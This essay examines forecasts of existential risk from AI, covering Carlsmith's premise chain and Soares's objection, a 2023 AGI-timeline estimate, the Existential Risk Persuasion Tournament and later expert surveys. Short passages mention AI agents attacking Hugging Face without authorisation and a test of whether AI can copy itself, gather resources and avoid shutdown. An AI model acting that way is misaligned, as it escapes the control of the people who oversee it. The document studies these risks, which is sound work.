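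The gap widens as the chain gets longer. The chance that six such steps all happen is 1.6 percent if they are unrelated and 27 percent if they all share one cause. If they share a cause and four have already happened, the chance that the last two also happen is 81 percent, close to Trump's chance in the markets.

A shared cause can also push the answer down. If one step has a 90 percent chance whenever the other has a 10 percent chance, the chance of both is 9 percent. Rapid progress in AI might do this by making dangerous systems more likely and also frightening governments into stopping them. So we can't assume that treating the steps as unrelated always makes the answer too low.

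### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's reply

Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5 percent for a three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares suspected that the format had produced most of it.

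Soares's figures for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then made off-the-cuff estimates for the six premises and got 69 percent. Doubling the number of steps lowered his result by eight points, even though he was on guard against the fallacy. But Carlsmith got 5 percent with the same six premises, and most of the gap between them comes from a real disagreement about AI rather than from the format.

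Carlsmith tried to check for this bias with a three-premise version, which also gave about 5 percent (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak reassurance because he had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. He also reframed the argument as a case that humanity will be fine, and got 95 percent. Soares pointed out that this changes nothing, since in that version humanity is fine if any one of the six dangers fails to occur. As a better test, Soares proposed listing what survival requires. For example, if it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75 percent) and a competent research community (60 percent), the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent.

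Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three, because a less competent community might still solve an easy problem. He also thinks multiplying is the right response to claims that do have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He would make shared causes into premises, so a forecaster who thinks Trump's chances depend on whether he is an unusually good campaigner should estimate that directly. Carlsmith also doubted that all his premises had much of a common cause, since how hard AI is to align has little to do with how soon it arrives.

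I think Carlsmith has the better of the argument about method.

A reader who finds 5 percent too low can say which premise should have a higher probability, which wouldn't be possible if Carlsmith had given only an overall figure. Soares's warning still applies to the probabilities of the individual premises, because most of them are middling, and Carlsmith might have chosen different ones if he had fully pictured the earlier steps coming true.

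A commenter on the forum post *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* objected more simply that a 5 percent chance of disaster means being 95 percent sure there won't be one, which the commenter considered "an awful lot of confidence". But a 50 percent chance would also need a defense, because it requires an average of about 89 percent on each of the six premises.

### Direct and multiplied estimates

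A survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides some evidence on how much multiplying lowers people's answers. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate a version of Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI is invented at some point. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7 percent. When asked directly for the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, the same people averaged 23.2 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. The multiplied figures were lower, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the gap was fairly small, perhaps because people adjusted one answer to fit the other.

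Two reviews of Carlsmith's report show larger gaps between the product of the six premises and the overall estimate. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall chance at 65 percent and said he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2023, superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment gave answers whose medians multiply to 0.2 percent, while their median overall estimate was 1 percent. Part of that gap arises because the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the product of its medians for each premise.

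Bates then produced a much lower estimate from the survey. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 percent, and their geometric mean was 1.6 percent. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The 1.6 percent is a poor guide to what anyone should believe. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, your probability of disaster is the ordinary average, 25.5 percent, whereas the geometric mean is 7 percent because it gives extra weight to the low figure. With independent draws, the ordinary average of Bates's simulated results should stay close to the original 18.7 percent. The random picking also combines one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment, although people who are optimistic about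 one tend to be optimistic about the other. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of a longer chain of steps to answer a different question. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in wide use, so AI that was smarter than people but more expensive would not count.

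The last column below gives invented figures for late 2026, with higher probabilities for the steps where the evidence has changed most and the other steps unchanged.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Illustration for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 95% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 90% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 70% |
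| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 80% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 11% |

The first two estimates look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI might need years of trial and error to learn skills that people take years to learn, but models have gone from simple coding help to research mathematics in less time than a doctorate takes. Their doubts are more reasonable for physical work, where practice is slow.

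The 16 percent estimate for cost is the lowest figure in the chain and probably the most mistaken. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that, which puts the bottom of their range at about 10¹⁶. By a common rule of thumb, a language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 200 billion calculations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 10¹³ calculations a second, a thousandth of the bottom of the range. Today's models can't do every job, and a hard task may need many copies, but a hundred copies would still do fewer calculations than the bottom of the range.

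Cheaper computation also makes the fifth step easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chip production to be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. The third and fifth steps therefore both depend largely on how much computation AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, so the 46 percent may already include some adjustment. But if AGI turns out to need little computation, both estimates should rise.

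Robots and the five possible derailments are harder to judge. None of the five had stopped AI progress by late 2026, but 17 years remain, and the chance of a derailment also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed one severe depression every 200 years, with a 50 percent chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline. That gives a 5 percent risk over 20 years, but less than 2 percent over the seven years to 2030.

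Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. They wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover the alternative routes. They also conditioned their probabilities in both directions, making war and regulation more likely in a world close to AGI. They invited readers to try other numbers and predicted that it would be hard to get above 10 percent, but in 2026 changing only four of them is enough.

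The 0.4 percent estimate may be lower than Carlsmith's 5 percent partly because it multiplies more steps. Carlsmith's six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61 percent, and the ten from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have one of 58 percent. Ten steps at Carlsmith's average would give 0.7 percent. The number of steps therefore affects the result a lot, but the two estimates answer different questions, so this doesn't prove that either uses the wrong number.

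The chance of an AI disaster by 2043 could be higher than 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a superintelligence able to kill everyone with a virus would need to do it only once, so its running costs and its skill at other jobs wouldn't matter. They left that possibility out because they took the contest to be about AI that does ordinary work in bulk.

### Where people disagree

The reviews of Carlsmith's argument show the strengths of estimating risk through a chain of premises. The table compares his figures, in percent, with those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, the superforecasters, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad.

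| | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

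The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Those premises multiply to 42 percent on their figures and 21 percent on his. Their lower overall estimate came from doubts about what would happen next, not about whether dangerous AI was coming. Their last three figures multiply to 0.5 percent, while his multiply to 25 percent. Evidence that AI is improving quickly, or that it is hard to align, would therefore do little to bring the two sides together.

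They would learn more by studying how societies respond to serious failures. Soares cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars but did not lead governments to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith cites Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. Soares also doubts that there will be a warning of that size, because he thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Historians could study the first disagreement, and AI researchers could study the second.

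Part of the gap comes from a disagreement that no forecasting record can settle. The superforecasters gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95 percent, and the answer depends partly on what makes a future good.

The exact totals deserve much less attention. If Carlsmith had raised the probability of every premise by ten percentage points, capped at 100 percent, his total would have been about 13 percent. Lowering them all by ten would have made it about 2 percent. The same changes move the estimate from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders between 0.03 and 2.3 percent, a more than 70-fold range. Nobody can judge the chance of a war over Taiwan, or of people regaining control of a rogue AI, to within ten points.

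## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its later scoring

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Most of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Participants estimated the chances of extinction and global catastrophe from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered dozens of shorter-range questions, including some about AI test scores and the price of hydrogen.

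The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts. Finally, everyone read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and could revise again. Clancy (2023) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

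The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. It also gave cash to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. For questions extending as far as 2100, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

To grade a forecast for 2100 with an ordinary scoring rule, an organizer would have to wait most of a century before paying any prizes.

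*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a substitute. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two independent teams, and pays each person less as the squared difference between their forecast and the other team's median grows. Someone who expects the other team to research a question carefully should do the same, because careful research is the best way to predict that team's forecast.

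People rewarded for agreeing may settle on an answer that nobody has thought about. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They win whether they all say 500 million after serious modeling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know somebody does, and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer.

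On questions with known outcomes, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those assigned to the Brier score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no accuracy incentive.

But the assumption that hard workers will agree is difficult to defend for AI. Suppose an expert believes the chance of extinction is 20 percent and expects the other team's median to be 3 percent. Reciprocal scoring rewards that expert for answering 3 percent. Karger and colleagues reply that useful information rarely stays private in a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. That is a good answer for facts, but a less good one for judgments about how AI systems will behave, which people can understand and still reject.

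The tournament avoided part of this problem by asking people separately what they believed and what they thought others would say, so nobody had to hide an unpopular belief to win. But no prize depended on the accuracy of beliefs about 2100.

### Three percent and 0.38 percent

The table gives the median final forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10 percent of the world's people within five years.

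| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates was much smaller for 2100 than for 2030. Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 percent by 2100, so the experts did not give high probabilities to every kind of disaster. Forecasters can get some guidance on asteroids from geological and astronomical records, but they have no such record for AI.

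The groups also did not differ greatly on when AI would become powerful. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The groups disagreed much more about its effects. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15 percent at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent.

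Answers varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, a 48-fold difference, while the two groups' medians differed only 8-fold. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered were spread fairly evenly between 0.1 percent and near-certainty. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

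The high estimates matter more than that enormous ratio, because it makes little practical difference whether someone says one in a billion or one in a trillion. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more and another quarter said between 3 and 12 percent, so the mean of their answers must be at least about 3.8 percent. Someone who would trust an AI expert picked at random should use that mean, which was probably well above 3.8 percent because some of the answers were so high.

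The published confidence intervals can also mislead. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that for extinction from any cause, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only twice the bottom. The interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the median superforecaster's answer, not how close that answer is to the truth.

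### How much the wording matters

People are also unused to thinking about very small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. When it asked them again in odds, with examples of rare events such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

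The new figure isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Karger had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, who should be harder to sway because they have firmer views or more practice with probabilities. But the tournament's background material on AI also gave them examples, listing seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent.

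The choice of participants could have skewed the medians in either direction. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. But Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong, which would have left a more worried group of superforecasters. The right answer may therefore lie outside the range of 0.38 to 3 percent.

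Some decisions depend heavily on which group's forecasts are used. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of the model, faster science is a bad choice under the experts' forecasts if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare, but the future would have to be worth vastly more under the superforecasters' forecasts. The choice of group matters less for other decisions, such as how to divide an extra $10,000 among the different risks, where both groups gave AI the largest share.

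### Few changed their minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* described the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions, but the two groups still disagreed at the end. Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

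Even that shift may have had little to do with persuasion. Karger thought the experts might have been reacting to news about growing interest in AI safety. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and dropouts can change a median even if nobody changes their forecast.

Karger recalled experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and superforecasters replying that this was one man's opinion. The tournament's format also hindered persuasion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described slow exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and had forgotten the details by the time anyone responded.

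Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less charitable explanation: they think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As this account predicts, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

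The evidence is suggestive, but someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give modest short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The misjudgment of other people's views is stronger evidence, and it helps explain why participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every cause. That result favors the skeptics if reciprocal scoring identifies good judgment. But it is weak evidence about AI itself, because most people in the tournament gave low numbers, so anyone who assumed that others thought as they did would have scored better by being a skeptic.

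### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The stalemate may have arisen because participants had too little time to understand the arguments about AI, which competed with dozens of other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the study's funder and the effective altruism community, so the project compared two opposed camps rather than typical members of any profession.

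Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the worried group's median was 25 percent and the skeptics' was 0.10 percent. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

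Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement.

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| The groups did not engage properly or understand each other | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explained little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI | Some evidence for |

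Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and the median skeptic had put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. So a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause of their disagreement.

To test the second explanation, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

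The skeptics' numbers show why. They gave about a 1 percent chance that evaluators would find such abilities, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. For those beliefs to be consistent, the estimate after a negative finding must satisfy:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

That gives x = 0.091 percent, so the skeptics' estimate would barely change in the outcome they considered 99 percent likely. If evaluators did find these abilities, the estimate would rise tenfold, even though the expected change is small.

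### The gap over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI, a 50 percent fall in population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that at least one of these would happen, and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

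Rodriguez took this to mean that the skeptics were not confident things would go well and only thought they would take longer to go badly. That is partly right, but the question changed both the deadline and the outcome, so it is unclear from the answers how much each change raised the estimate. If the skeptics had spread their 30 percent evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2 percent would have fallen before 2100, about 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. They must have been thinking largely of later centuries, or of harms that fall short of extinction or collapse, or both.

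The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The skeptics generally expected the world to change slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

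Four centuries is a long time for such obstacles to delay a system that can do nearly all mental work, including designing better robots. The skeptics' position depends heavily on that delay, and the institute listed it among the questions that still needed an explanation. The worried group's argument also has a gap. People drove other species to extinction through hunting and farming over thousands of years, so the comparison can't show that AI would cause human extinction before 2100.

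### The first results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

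| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the average logarithmic penalty is about 1.6 for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters. Forecasting 50 percent every time would have given a penalty of 0.69. The four misses were all in the same direction, but they are not independent, since language models improved quickly in general.

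Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate categories of participant were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. A general tendency to expect rapid technological change would have made the experts look better on AI and worse on green technology, so their advantage on AI may not reflect special insight.

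Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, reports correlations near zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. This was the most important result for extinction risk. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view on whether AI would cause human extinction.

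### Eighteen more months of underestimates

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

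Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems that its AI agents had found, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

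Todd's scorecard is informal. He mostly compared central estimates with outcomes instead of applying a scoring rule, and he graded himself, though not leniently. He also covered a period of unusually fast progress, which favored high forecasts. Still, the errors run in the same direction as those in the institute's check, and some are so large that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by this point. This slightly supports the superforecasters' view that society absorbs new abilities slowly, although the effects may only be delayed.

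### From test scores to extinction

These misses should reduce trust in the superforecasters on timing. In 2022 they gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 percent. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2030 and 2050 were low partly because they expected the necessary technology to arrive later, so those estimates are now hard to defend as they stand.

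Asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1 percent, more than four times their estimate without that assumption. Arrival before 2030 might raise the estimate further, since more of the century would remain for something to go wrong. But a superforecaster who admitted being badly wrong about the pace of AI, and changed no other belief, could still reasonably end up well below the experts' 3 percent.

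The experts gave the actual result on the Mathematical Olympiad 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. A person who had trusted the two groups equally on AI's mathematical progress should afterward favor the experts by 3.7 to 1, or 79 percent to 21. The experts' better record on AI would support their view of extinction this strongly only if people who expected faster progress also expected extinction, and people who expected slower progress did not.

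The tournament's data suggest that participants' short-range forecasts are only weakly linked to how much they worry about AI. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-range forecasts hardly differed. When two groups give an event the same probability, its occurrence can't favor either of them. The worried participants therefore can't use the Olympiad result to support their view of extinction, nor can the skeptics use their good records in geopolitics to dismiss it. Neither group's record includes a case in which people could see what an AI system did when it was strong enough to take over.

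Evidence about what AI systems do without authorization is more relevant than any mathematics score, and both camps in the 2023 project said it would change their views. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer to that kind of evidence. It should worry a skeptic who thought such behavior was purely theoretical, though breaking into one company is much easier than surviving a determined effort by governments to shut an AI down.

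## What surveyed experts and AI forecasters say

Only 29 AI experts answered the 2022 tournament's question about extinction by 2100. Much larger groups have since answered similar questions, and in 2026 researchers began asking AI models too. Typical answers range from a fraction of a percent to 70 percent, partly because respondents disagree and partly because the questions differed.

### One disaster in three wordings

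*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in the fall of 2023 and was the third in a series that began in 2016. Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a takeover that left everyone alive would count. Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the question.

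| What causes the disaster | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this disaster, so the mean in the last row should be no higher than the mean in the first. But it is about three percentage points higher, which is unlikely to be sampling error, and the 2022 survey had a gap of about five points in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among forecasters in Istanbul, who rated a diplomatic break as more likely when the question included a cause for it.

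The 100-year deadline lowered the mean estimate by less than two points. Either the worried researchers mostly expected the disaster within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. Respondents also expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has. They collectively gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but AI did so in three. Because the deadline made so little difference, correcting the timetable alone would not raise these estimates much.

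All three medians are 5 or 10 percent, as one would expect if people answer in round numbers. When few people choose 6, 7, 8 or 9, the median stays at 5 until half the group says 10 or more, and then it jumps to 10. The share of respondents who said 10 percent or more ranged from 41 to 51 percent across the wordings, so a difference of at most ten points in that share separates a median of 5 percent from one of 10 percent.

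Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap.

### Who answers

About 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted responded. That rate is normal for a large survey of specialists, but people who worry about AI may be more willing to take part. If the other 85 percent would have given an average estimate of 5 percent, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 7 percent instead of 16.

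Nobody knows how the experts who didn't respond to these surveys would have answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents to the 2016 survey, which had a 21 percent response rate, with 399 researchers who had not replied. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country, but this comparison can't show whether their opinions differed. Skeptics sometimes decline to take part on principle. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and one invitee refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire".

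A survey at Harvard in March 2026 had a much stronger selection effect. The physicist Greg Kestin hosted a talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and asked the audience almost the same question before and after it. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. The median before the talk was already ten times the AI researchers' median.

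These people had chosen to attend an event about human extinction, but they were also asked a different question. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes one of the main ways to avoid a disaster. They also offered seven ranges instead of a blank space, five of them above 20 percent. People may take the available options as a hint about a reasonable answer, as some members of the public seemed to do in the tournament researchers' experiment with odds. The Harvard figures can't show how much each difference mattered.

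The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Some newcomers may have learned something important, and some may have felt pressure to agree, though the poll was anonymous.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

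Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The middle row below comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

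| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

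The middle row also gives a rough idea of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, and w were the chance of the rapid one, the figures for 2050 would have to satisfy:

5% × w + 1% × (1 − w) = 2%

That makes w 25 percent. The same calculation gives 24 percent for 2030 and 38 percent for 2100. These are approximations, because medians need not be exactly consistent with each other and AI progress could fall between the two scenarios. The panel also answered five months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up sharply. For someone who now considers the rapid scenario very likely but otherwise trusts the panel, the relevant estimate is the 10 percent by 2100 in the bottom row, rather than 5 percent.

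The experts thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not, with a median forecast of 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. In the tournament, superforecasters had given lower estimates than AI experts for both extinction and catastrophe, so their doubts seem to be about very large disasters. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and less often from military systems.

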